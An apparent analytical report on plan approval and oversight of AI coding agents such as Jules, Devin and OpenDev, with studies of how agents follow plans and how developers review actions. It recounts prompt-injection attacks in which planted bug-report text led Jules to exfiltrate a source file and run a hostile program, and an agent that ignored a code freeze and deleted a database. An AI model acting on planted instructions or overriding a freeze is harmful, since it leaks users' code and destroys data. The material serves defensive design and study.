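Thirty seconds is long enough to glance at a plan and stop the timer, but rarely long enough to follow the links and check the code. The default therefore suits a user who is already watching and can ask for more time.

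### Blocking edits until approval

Some tools enforce the pause for approval. xAI's terminal coding agent has a planning mode in which the harness lets the agent edit only the plan file until the user approves the plan. xAI's *Plan Mode* explains that the other editing tools stay blocked even if the user has set the agent to approve all its own actions. The automatic settings don't skip the plan review either. The user can approve the plan, ask for changes, comment on a single line or quit.

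Lemkin's freeze had no such enforcement. xAI's block might not have saved his database either, because it applies to editing tools but not to the command line. xAI warns that a shell command can still write to a file during planning, and if the user has turned on automatic approval, the agent can run that command without asking. Subagents, which the main agent starts to help with parts of a task, inherit the automatic approval but not the block on edits.

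OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, takes a stricter approach. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a planning mode in which the harness lists only read-only tools for the model to request. This closes the gap in xAI's design as long as none of the listed tools can run arbitrary commands.

Bui combines this restriction with other safeguards, because an agent that can run any shell command has too many ways to do damage. OpenDev also has safety instructions in the model's input, approval rules for individual actions, checks inside the tools (such as a list of dangerous command patterns) and hooks that let users block an action. Bui intends each safeguard to keep working if another fails. The instructions are the weakest, for the reason Lemkin discovered.

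A tool that only reads can still leak data, because the address of a requested web page can contain private text. An attacker could use this to get around plan approval in Jules.

### What it takes to stop a harmful action

When plan approval is meant to catch misunderstandings, leaving a plan unread does limited harm, because the developer still sees the code before merging it and the worst result is usually some wasted work. It therefore makes sense to approve plans automatically when a timer runs out, since most plans are good enough and waiting for a person would delay all of them.

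Reviewing a pull request cannot prevent data theft, because the theft is complete before the pull request exists. Plan approval can prevent it only if the agent can do nothing harmful before the user approves, silence counts as refusal, and new requests need new approval. In May 2025, Jules met none of these conditions.

### Before the plan appears

In Embrace The Red's *Google Jules*, Rehberger describes asking Jules to look at a bug report in which he had planted instructions. The main agent, which could already read files and open web pages, followed the instructions. It read a source file and sent the entire contents to his server before it proposed a plan, so the user had no chance to object.

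Restricting command-line access to the worker agents did not prevent the attack, which didn't need the command line. The attack worked because nothing limited which sites the planning agent could contact. Rehberger recommended an allowlist for the tool that opens web pages, or requiring a person's approval each time Jules used it.

Jules could also leak text from the conversation through images in the chat window, as Devin could. Rehberger at first said this attack followed an automatic approval, but while writing the post he realised it needed no approval either.

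Set-up also happens before the user sees a plan, and it carries the same risk from malicious packages as in Codex. Such a package could steal the project's code even if the user later rejects the plan.

Google did not prepare users for this in its public descriptions. When Jules entered public beta on 20 May 2025, *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) said that users' data stays isolated within the execution environment. Rehberger reported his findings to Google the next day. As of July 2026, Google's *FAQ* was more cautious. It said that the virtual machine had internet access and advised users to treat it like a public or shared computer and to keep secrets out of their repositories.

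### When nobody answers

In Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, Rehberger describes a test in which the plan did expose the attack. He again planted instructions in a bug report, and Jules produced a plan that included the malicious steps. Nobody approved the plan, but when the timer ran out, Jules downloaded and ran a hostile program, and Rehberger gained remote control of the virtual machine.

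Someone reading the plan could have stopped that attack. In the library's case, a step to download and run an unfamiliar program would have nothing to do with fines, and even somebody who can't program might question it. Rehberger called the design a good one because he thought a detailed plan would probably contain signs of an attack, unless the attacker had targeted the planning agent itself. But Jules was not required to wait for a person to approve the plan. Restricting its internet access would also have hindered the attack.

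He puts the first timer at 20 seconds in one post and 30 in the other, but in both he says Google later extended it to 120. The extra time helps someone who is looking at the screen but does little for someone who has left their desk.

In July 2026, Google's documentation still described a timer, of unstated length, after which Jules would approve the plan itself if the user had navigated away from the page. The timer therefore applied to the users least likely to have read the plan. Google told users they did not need to "babysit" Jules and offers notifications when a plan is ready, but a user who misses one may return to find the work done.

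Programs can also start Jules tasks through an API. Jules approves the plans for these tasks automatically by default, according to Google's *Quickstart*. A developer who wants to review them has to turn on a setting that requires explicit approval, which Google's *Sessions* describes. A separate option opens a pull request automatically once the changes are ready. If a team uses that option and leaves approval off, the pull request may be the first thing anyone reads.

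| How the agent runs | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Jules on the website, after the user leaves the page | Jules approves the plan after a timer runs out |
| Jules through the API, default setting | Jules approves the plan automatically |
| Jules through the API, explicit approval required | The task waits |
| Devin, default setting | Devin proceeds after thirty seconds |
| Devin, after the user clicks "Wait for my approval" | Devin waits |
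| xAI's planning mode | The block on edits remains until the user approves or quits |

Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) announced a second agent for plans that no person reads. It criticises and refines them before Jules starts coding. Google reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%. This is probably a relative reduction, in which case a team that had 200 failures in 1,000 tasks would now have about 181.

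That is a useful gain in quality, but it is not evidence of safety. A hijacked agent can complete its assigned task and also steal data, and a count of failed tasks would miss the theft. The critic might flag an out-of-place download, but the same planted text might also mislead it if the plan includes that text. The critic also cannot supply a fact the user knows, such as the library's holiday closures, unless the project contains it.

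TestingCatalog's *Google tests fully autonomous plan in Jules agent* described an experimental option, tested by Google, that would let Jules merge its own pull requests. This would remove human review of the finished code as well as the plan. The report suggested that a team could reverse a bad merge, but that would restore only the code and would not undo a data leak or anything the new code had already done.

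### Requests made later in a session

When Rehberger tested Jules, it proposed a plan only at the start of a session. If the user gave it another task in the same conversation, it used its tools without a new plan or confirmation. In the library's case, the developer might carefully approve the repair to the fines and then add, "Please look at this other bug report." If that report contained planted instructions, Jules could act on them with no further check.

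Requiring a new plan and a new approval for every new task would have helped. Google's later guide says Jules will respond to feedback during a task and replan "if needed". Jules therefore decides whether to replan, and Google does not explain whether the user must approve the new plan. The user can pause Jules at any time, but has to notice the problem first.

Planning again after each request would still leave Jules open to attack through web search. Since August 2025, Jules has been able to search the web for documentation and examples while it works, so it can encounter planted instructions after the user has approved the plan. The plan would show no sign of an attack because Jules wrote it before reading those instructions.

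### Listing outside addresses in the plan

Rehberger's most specific proposal for that problem is that Jules would list in its plan every outside site it would contact, and connect to no others. The plan for the library's bug might list no sites, or only the programming language's documentation. If Jules later read a planted instruction to send the code to a stranger's server, it would not connect because that server would not be on the list.

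A reviewer can check such a list quickly, without understanding the code. It would also be much shorter than an allowlist that has to serve every project, such as OpenAI's preset for Codex.

The harness would have to enforce the list, though, by copying the approved addresses into a network filter outside the agent's control. If the list were only text in the plan, a hijacked agent could ignore it, just as Replit's agent ignored the freeze. The harness would also need to limit network access during planning, since Jules could leak a file before the plan existed.

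The proposal would be somewhat less convenient. An agent often learns which documentation it needs only after a test fails, so it would have to stop and ask for access to another address. Frequent requests would bring back approval fatigue, and data could still leak through approved sites, as it can with Codex. An organisation could reduce the number of requests by allowing a few low-risk documentation sites in advance and requiring approval only for the rest.

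Rehberger's other advice largely matched his advice for Devin, including closing the network by default and keeping secrets away from the agent. He also told users to be careful with bug reports from strangers. In August 2025, shortly after Jules left beta, he wrote that as far as he could tell, Google had not entirely fixed the weaknesses. Google had asked to see his posts in advance but had not told him the status of any fixes. It is unclear how many of the attacks would work today, but Google's 2026 documentation still described open internet access and automatic approval.

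### Planning in Antigravity

Antigravity, the successor to Jules, also produces written plans. Google introduced it in November 2025 and said its agents would create task lists, implementation plans, screenshots and browser recordings so that users could check the work without reading a long log of tool calls.

Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering* describes a feature called Orchestrator that also separates planning from coding, but mainly to save time and computing. It switches between two Gemini 4 models during a task. Carbon can study the project and write the plan, and then the faster Hydrogen writes the code and runs the tests. If Hydrogen gets stuck, Orchestrator switches back to Carbon. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Google found that the pair succeeded nearly as often as Carbon alone, finished 19% faster and used 24% less of the user's quota.

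Using two models does not by itself make the agent safer. A planning model that can read private files and contact any site has the same weakness as the planning agent in Jules, however good its plans are. Antigravity's Remote Agents also run in cloud virtual machines, and Google describes users who start a job, leave, and return to a pull request. Those users face the same questions about network access and unanswered plans as Jules users did.

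Teams leaving Jules can export every session to a local folder, including the request, plan, full activity log and code changes. They can use these records to compare what Jules planned with what it did.

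## Experiments on whether agents follow their plans

Users often report that agents depart from plans they have approved. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to identify the failures they described. Of the 6,623 failures, 11.5% were departures from the expected course of work, such as an approved plan. Only two complaints were more common: agents that kept running without making progress (15.4%) and agents that ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%).

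These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents depart from a plan. Two research groups have measured this more directly by comparing plans with records of what agents did. Both in effect distinguish between declared and enforced plans. A declared plan is text in the model's input, which the model may or may not follow. With an enforced plan, the harness controls the work, for example by giving the model one step at a time. Approving a plan lets the agent start, but doesn't by itself make the harness enforce the plan.

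### Four phases, eight plans

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied declared plans using SWE-agent, an open-source harness. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from projects on GitHub. SWE-agent's standard instructions tell the model to work in four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
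3. Patching: change the code to fix the bug.
4. Validation: run that test again and write others to check the fix.

The researchers ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) on all 500 problems under eight versions of this plan, for 16,000 runs in total. The last column below excludes DeepSeek-R1 because it often broke down under the altered plans. For example, when the plan ended with a summary, DeepSeek-R1 made badly formatted tool requests in 413 of the 500 runs, so we can learn little from those runs about whether it would have followed the plan.

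| Plan setting | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Baseline for the other settings |
| No plan | Fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, and more for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Reproduction removed | Fell for all three |
| Validation removed | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini and slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added before navigation and after validation | Fell for DeepSeek-V3, with little change for the others |
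| Summary of changes added at the end | Almost no change |
| Patching moved before reproduction | Fell moderately for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, with almost no change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rose for all three |

### Scoring a run

To measure compliance, Liu and colleagues sort an agent's actions into phases and calculate three fractions:

- Phase compliance (PPC) is the number of planned phases that appear in the run, divided by the number in the plan.
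- Order compliance (POC) is the largest number of planned phases that first appear in the planned order, again divided by the number in the plan.
- Phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of phases in the plan, divided by that number plus the number of different unplanned phases in the run.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures, PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3), where 1 means perfect compliance. A low value on one measure lowers the overall score. The agent can return to an earlier phase without losing points.

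Suppose an agent is given the standard plan and asked to fix the library's bug, which charges a reader a fine for a Sunday when the library was closed. It writes a test for a book due on Saturday and returned on Monday. Then it reads the fines module, changes it, runs the existing tests and stops. The agent has reproduced the bug, navigated and patched, but it skipped validation because it didn't rerun its new test. Running the existing tests counts as an unplanned phase.

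Three of the four planned phases appear, so PPC = 3/4 = 0.75. Reproduction comes before navigation, so at most two phases (such as navigation and patching) are in the planned order, and POC = 2/4 = 0.5. One phase is unplanned, so PPF = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The overall score is (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(1/3) = 0.3^(1/3), or about 0.67.

The formula doesn't measure how much harm an unplanned action does. An agent that completed all four phases in order and also ran the existing tests would score 0.8^(1/3), or about 0.93. An agent that deleted a database table instead of running the tests would get the same score if the deletion counted as one unplanned phase. The measure can therefore show whether an agent works in the prescribed way, but not whether it stays within safe limits.

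### Following the plan, or following habit

Under the standard plan, average compliance was fairly high:

| Model | Compliance, solved problems | Compliance, unsolved problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.90 | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 38.4% |

Devstral-small went through the four phases in order almost every time and lost points only for extra work, such as running existing tests. The other models often skipped reproduction.

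Much of Devstral-small's compliance came from its default behavior, since most of its runs followed the same order even without a plan. When told to patch before reproducing the bug, it usually reproduced the bug first anyway. Its order compliance on solved problems fell from 0.99 to 0.75, exactly the score the formula gives a run that swaps those two phases.

The plan still had some influence. When it left out reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did so less consistently and solved fewer problems than with no plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan can be worse than none. A user who deletes a step to save time may therefore discourage the agent from doing something useful that it would have done unprompted.

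The influence of habit is a problem for approvers, because the most valuable part of a review is often a correction to what the agent would otherwise have done. In the library's case, the agent would probably read the fines module and run some tests whatever the plan contained. The developer's instruction to use the calendar of closing days goes against the agent's first idea, so it may be the part the agent is most likely to drop. However, the experiment changed only the broad phases and did not test corrections like this.

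Software can also lose a correction before the model sees it. In *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a late 2025 thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that agents ignored changes typed into a plan. In reply, someone acknowledged a known bug that sometimes kept edits from reaching the agent carrying out the plan. Asking the agent to restate an edited plan before it starts work would reveal a missing edit but wouldn't guarantee that the agent follows the plan.

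### Does compliance help?

All four models solved more problems with the standard plan than without it, but it is less clear that following the plan more closely helped. Solved runs were significantly more compliant than unsolved ones only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, and the differences were small. For GPT-5 mini, solved runs were slightly less compliant. It often skipped reproduction on easy problems, where the bug report contained enough information to find the fault, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

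The plan sometimes made agents do worse. In 31 cases across the four models, an agent failed all three runs with the standard plan but succeeded without a plan. The researchers found that agents with the plan had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing their patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and fixed the bug. The agents may have memorized some of these fixes during training, since the projects are public.

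Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using compliance as a warning signal rather than training agents to maximise it. The harness could respond to a low score by reminding the agent of the plan or revising the plan. Reminders increased the number of problems solved, but compliance barely changed for three models and fell for DeepSeek-R1, so it isn't clear that reminders worked by making agents follow the plan more closely.

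The researchers also tried SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13% lower on average. That comparison used only 31 problems, because the researchers excluded any that no model could solve with the standard plan.

### Checking every step

In September 2026, a second study looked at plans that the agents wrote themselves. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three newer models on SWE-bench Verified, two sets of website tasks and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They compared three conditions:

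- No declared plan: the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last.
- A declared plan: the model first writes a plan, which goes into its input, and then works in the same way as before.
- An enforced plan: the model chooses a type of plan, and a program written for that type controls the order of the work.

For the second condition, the researchers checked whether the agent in each run carried out every step of the plan in order. They allowed extra actions in between and ignored steps that no action could match. On SWE-bench Verified, agents followed the whole plan in 25.4% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 23.5% with Qwen3.6-35B and 12.1% with Gemma-4-26B. On WebArena, one of the sets of website tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs.

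Agents kept to long plans less often. With Qwen3.6-35B on the coding tasks, the share of plans kept fell from 48% for plans of fewer than four steps to 22% for four or five steps, 14% for six or seven, and 6% for eight to ten. The strict test could produce this decline by itself, even if the agent doesn't lose track of long plans, because each extra step is another chance to depart from the plan. An agent with a constant 75% chance of keeping each step would keep 42% of three-step plans (0.75³), 24% of five-step plans, 13% of seven-step plans and 8% of nine-step plans, which is close to the observed results.

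The test's percentages are also less certain than they look. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.35. The automatic check agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. People may disagree about whether an agent that took a detour still followed its plan.

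### When a program controls the steps

Oota and colleagues built programs for four types of plan. A *predefined* plan is complete before work starts and never changes. A *sequential* plan proceeds one step at a time, and the agent may revise the remaining steps after each result. A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals, which a coordinating agent assigns to workers. In a *search* plan, the agent writes up to four plans, tries each from a fresh start and has a model choose the best result.

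On SWE-bench Verified, a declared plan made little difference to two of the models and helped the third somewhat. All three did better when a program enforced the type of plan they had chosen:

| Model | Solved, no plan | Solved, declared plan | Solved, enforced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% |

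Oota and colleagues also report a much larger gain on the household tasks, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate rose from 48% with a declared plan to 92% with an enforced one. The 92% comes from using search plans for every task, which the researchers could identify as the best type only after trying all four. When the model chose the plan type itself, it succeeded 72% of the time.

Enforced plans may help partly because a search plan gets several attempts. To test this, the researchers let agents try each task three times without a plan and had a model choose the best attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached only 53% on the household tasks this way, so enforcing a plan had an advantage beyond the extra attempts. On the coding tasks it reached 41.0%, almost the same as with an enforced plan, and Qwen3.6-35B reached 30.4%. The study therefore doesn't show that enforcing a plan works better for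 coding than making several attempts without one.

Enforcing a plan also didn't ensure that the agent finished it. The program kept the steps in order, but each run allowed a limited number of actions. On the coding tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed an average of 1.4 of the 4.8 steps in its predefined plans and finished the whole plan in 1% of runs. It completed every step of its sequential plans, but the agent could revise those as it worked, and the researchers scored it against the latest version. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the agent followed the version a person might have approved at the start.

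A second model graded the quality of the household plans from 0 to 3, and the grades barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded (0.18 at most). Most of the average grades were above 2.4, so the sample may have contained too few bad plans to show how much a bad plan matters.

### Why the two results differ

Both groups used the same 500 coding problems, but their results differ, mainly because they measured compliance differently. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for four broad phases that nearly any repair involves, and found compliance scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Oota and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the agent omitted any specific step, and found that agents kept to only 12% to 25% of their plans.

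An approver usually reads specific steps, so the stricter test is closer to what they want to know. But that test treats all omissions alike. An agent that skips "look for similar functions" because it has already found the right one fails, just like an agent that ignores the calendar of closing days.

The studies agree that putting a plan in a model's input doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, and that agents can solve a problem without following the plan. They also found large differences between models, so a team can't assume that an agent will treat plans the same way after a model upgrade.

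Neither study tested a plan that a user had approved. Liu and colleagues gave the same general instructions for every bug, and in the second study the models wrote plans that nobody reviewed. An agent might follow a plan more closely after a user has discussed and accepted it, or it might ignore a correction that conflicts with its usual behavior, and these experiments can't show which is more likely.

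The tasks were also short. The benchmark labels 455 of its 500 bugs as fixable by a developer in under an hour, and Oota and colleagues limited agents to 24 steps. Coding agents now often take on work that would fill a person's day, which leaves more time for surprises and departures from the plan. But the best models now available may follow plans better than the smaller or older ones tested. In the Reddit posts, the share of failures that involved instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over 18 months. Better models could explain this decline, but so could an increase in other complaints.

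### When an agent should ask again

An agent that never departs from its plan would also be a problem, because a plan written before the work starts can rest on a mistake. Suppose the developer has approved using the library's calendar of closing days. The agent then discovers that the calendar covers only the current year, but some unpaid fines are older. For those fines, it could exclude only Sundays from the days charged, cancel the fines, or ask the staff for the missing dates. The choice affects what readers owe, so the agent should stop and ask the developer.

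If the function that counts days turns out to be in a different file from the one the agent expected, it can just open that file. Asking about every such detail would lead to approval fatigue. A useful rule is to ask again when a change would affect something the person had a reason to decide. This would usually include cases where:

- an assumption in the plan is false and there are several reasonable ways to continue;
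- the agent needs to change files, data or systems that the plan didn't mention;
- the next action would be hard to undo;
- the agent can't carry out a check that the plan promised.

In the user posts that Mittal and colleagues studied, 4.2% of the failures involved agents that took consequential actions without asking, and 1.2% involved agents that asked when they should have continued. Only 0.5% involved an agent that kept following a plan after events had made it unsuitable. This last problem may be underreported, because the agent appears to be doing as it was told.

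*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how people use coding agents, describes a real session in which the agent paused to ask which workflow the user preferred and offered options. In another session, a user asked for a change to a README file and the agent began running installation commands, so the user had to interrupt it and repeat the request. *Wink* (2026), which examines a deployed coding agent, classifies such unrequested changes separately from ignored instructions, because the agent may do the requested work and still alter unrelated files.

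The harness can enforce part of the rule. If the library's plan lists the fines module, its tests and the calendar, the harness could block changes to any other file until the user approves them, without having to assess whether they are sensible. The block would have to cover shell commands too, unlike the one in xAI's planning mode. The harness can't detect a false assumption about closing days, so the model would still have to detect it and check with the user.

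### Replanning in current tools

In most of the tools whose replanning is documented, the agent has considerable freedom to decide when to change a plan. Jules, for example, can replan even if the user hasn't commented. Google's *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* describes a reviewer model that examines Jules's code before Jules submits it. If the reviewer finds a problem, Jules can replan and try again, possibly several times. This may improve the code, but the final version may follow a different plan from the one the user approved.

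OpenDev, the open-source agent that allows only read-only tools during planning, gets all its tools once the user approves the plan. According to Bui, it can then call the planner again if a test reveals a deeper problem, two libraries conflict or the task turns out to be larger than expected. These are sensible reasons to replan, but the agent has to recognise them, and it already has the tools to continue without a new plan. In an earlier version, planning was a separate mode. The agent sometimes failed to leave it and could not edit anything until a person intervened.

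Some systems control when an agent gets a plan but don't force the agent to follow it. In *PAUSE* (2026), the harness lets the agent explore the project freely but blocks its first attempt to edit the source code. A planning model then writes a plan based on what the agent has found so far, and the harness adds it to the conversation as a message from the user. After that, the harness leaves the agent to decide how to use the plan. A product could use the same pause to ask a person to approve the plan, which should contain fewer guesses than one written at the start because it is based on the actual code.

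Users can also enforce some parts of a plan. Anthropic's documentation says that a deny rule in Claude Code blocks a tool in every permission mode, including the one that skips permission requests. If a plan rules out a tool, a deny rule can stop the agent from using it even after the agent replans. But a rule can't make the agent use the library's calendar. The developer has to check for that in the finished code, preferably with a test for a book that was due just before a public holiday.

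## Studies of how developers review plans and actions

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command or take some other action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Part of the gap arises because most of the requests probably concern harmless commands, and because rejecting a plan can simply be a way to ask for a better one. But a survey, several field studies and a large experiment suggest that attention also matters, because developers think hard about plans and finished code but much less about what the agent does in between.

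### A survey of 203 developers

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how carefully they review an agent's code and how closely they look at its actions before approving them. The two checks catch different problems. If an agent reads a password file or deletes a database table while working, the finished code may not show it, so a developer who studies every line can still miss it.

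The researchers recruited people in August and September 2026 through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast.

The survey listed seven types of action and asked how often respondents approved each without close review. The share who often did so was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). Other types included opening personal or customer data, changing deployment or database settings, and running destructive commands. Careful code reviewers did only slightly better than other developers:

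| | Often approved at least one type without close review | Did not | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 (61%) | 41 | 64/41 = 1.56 |
| Other developers | 65 (67%) | 32 | 65/32 = 2.03 |

The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. Dividing 1.56 by 2.03 gives an odds ratio of 0.77, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.41 to 1.42. Careful code reviewers might be much more careful about actions than other developers, or somewhat less careful. The survey is too small to tell which, or to show that the groups behave alike. The firmer finding is that 61% of people who read an agent's code carefully still often approve some of its actions with little checking.

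"At least one type" includes someone who checks everything except web access. But some developers do seem more prone than others to approving without a close look. The lowest rate for any of the seven types was 21%. If every type had that rate, and each person's habits for the seven types were unrelated, 1 − 0.79⁷, or 81%, of developers would approve at least one type without a close look. The survey found 64%, so many of the same people must be approving several types this way.

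Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of request without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't make up for it with closer checks or extra safeguards either.

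Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without checking them closely. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to examine.

These answers describe what people remember and are willing to admit. Respondents may disagree about what "often" or "close review" means, and some probably understated a habit that sounds careless. The survey can't show whether any approved actions did harm, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. The researchers also didn't ask about lists of pre-approved commands, which stop some requests from appearing. The sample wasn't random, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

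Even so, the safeguard that survey respondents used most, requiring approval or a warning before risky actions (63%), only works if somebody reads the request. Just 20% logged or audited what their agents had done, so most would have trouble finding a bad approval afterwards.

### How developers build and check plans

Developers put far more effort into planning. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) observed 13 experienced developers working with agents and surveyed 99 others. Eleven of the 13 were building something new, and all eleven controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a plan that a person had written.

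Two of the plans had about 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at once. This caution fits the plan-following experiments, where agents rarely completed every step of a long plan. The surveyed developers were more optimistic, with 28 describing agents as suitable for carrying out well-defined plans and only two as unsuitable. Both results can be right because an agent can skip a step and still produce code that its user likes. Developers were less favourable about letting agents do the high-level planning, with 13 mentions for and 23 against.

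Saving themselves work later was a common reason for planning among the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers broke tasks into small pieces, told the agent which approach to take, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. After that they rarely watched the agent work.

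Several developers then treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One said he looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between. This is risky because agents often depart from their plans. The developers in this study mostly delegated small tasks, which limited how far an agent could stray.

A year later some people were delegating much more. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers and analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. One Reddit user reported leaving agents to run for days with a good plan. To make plans reliable enough for that, developers had the agent interview them about missing details, or had one model write the plan and another criticise it until the two models agreed. They also wrote down what the agent must not do. One wrote a "change contract" that listed the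 files the agent could edit, the behaviour he expected and what the agent had to leave alone.

Zup, a Brazilian software company, met the same demand when it built a coding agent for its own staff. The agent at first started working as soon as it received a request. Pinto, Camargo and colleagues (2026) report in *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* that this caused trouble on complex or high-stakes tasks, where developers wanted to check the agent's strategy before it changed anything. Zup added a planning mode that lets developers review, edit or reject a plan before the agent carries it out.

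Zup's developers also chose how closely to supervise individual actions. In approval mode, a person confirms every file edit and shell command, while autonomous mode interrupts far less. Pinto and colleagues saw developers start in approval mode and move to autonomous mode as they gained confidence, without pressure from the company. The researchers consider this a good way to introduce an agent, and it probably is. But they give no counts, and developers' growing confidence doesn't prove that the agent is reliable, since they may not have noticed its mistakes.

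Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, had earlier tried plan approval with HULA, an agent for its own engineers. HULA drafted a plan for them to revise or approve, then wrote the code. Huang and colleagues cite an agent in an issue tracker, apparently HULA, that succeeded completely in only 8% of uses. A task can fail at any point from the request to the finished change, so the figure is weak evidence of how good the plans were or how carefully the engineers read them.

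### A plan mode for spreadsheets

None of these studies compared working with a plan to working without one. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for spreadsheets. The Microsoft researchers recruited 24 people who regularly used spreadsheets and knew how to write formulas. Each participant did one task with a planning mode and a similar task with Act Mode, in which the agent started work immediately. Half the participants created a budget and a schedule, and the other half searched through data to choose a holiday and a film. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and tools.

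In the planning mode, the agent could read the workbook but not change it. It asked about anything unclear, then presented a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. The user could edit the plan, run all of it, or run only the first few steps and look at the result.

An early prototype used one agent for both planning and execution, with instructions for each phase, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet during the planning phase. The researchers then built a separate planning agent without editing tools. OpenDev takes the same approach for code.

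The planning mode changed when people explained what they wanted:

| Average for each task | Planning mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements given after seeing the agent's edits | 14% | 41% |
| Messages spent refining the result | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| All messages | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Text the model generated, in tokens of about four characters | 11,000 | 17,000 |

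Most of the change came from the agent's questions. Participants answered 88 of the 99 it asked. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan at all, and only two used the controls for editing it directly. Yet 14 praised the ability to edit or reorder the steps, and having the controls made people feel in charge even when they didn't use them.

The finished workbooks were similar in both modes, and participants were about equally satisfied with them (22 of 24 with planning, 23 without). They still preferred the planning mode on most questions about creativity and collaboration, especially for building a spreadsheet from scratch. Those who had stated many requirements at the start tended to enjoy Act Mode more, probably because the planning mode's questions added little to what they had already said.

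The preference may partly reflect how the researchers introduced the tools. They demonstrated the planning mode's controls in a tutorial, while Act Mode was a plain chat. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the result, because it has since added the feature to Excel. The tasks took only about 15 minutes, so there was little chance of losing hours of work to a wrong assumption.

Some of this should carry over to code. A programmer who asks an agent to fix how a library system charges fines will also leave out details, and a question about closing days can reveal them before the agent writes anything. Users of coding agents may also be passive reviewers, who answer questions readily but accept the plan as written. If so, designers should ask users about important choices rather than rely on them to notice those choices in step five of a plan.

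Other results may not transfer to coding. A missing row for rent in a household budget is easy to see, but a mistake in code can stay hidden for months, so catching it in the plan is worth more. Programmers are also better able to criticise a technical plan than most spreadsheet users. The study provides no evidence about safety, because it did not test whether participants would notice a harmful step planted in a plan.

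### Why people stop reading requests

Anthropic planted dangerous commands in individual permission requests, not in plans, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused one. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed one ordinary request on the screen into a dangerous one, but approving it never ran the command.

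Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, this compares different people at different stages, and those who reached 50 requests may have worked faster or less carefully from the start. Still, the decline is consistent with approval fatigue. Each request interrupts the work and nearly all are harmless, so people learn to click "approve".

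The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with real customers. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore an uncertain estimate of how often professionals would catch such a command at work.

Requiring approval for every action can lead users to turn off the requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

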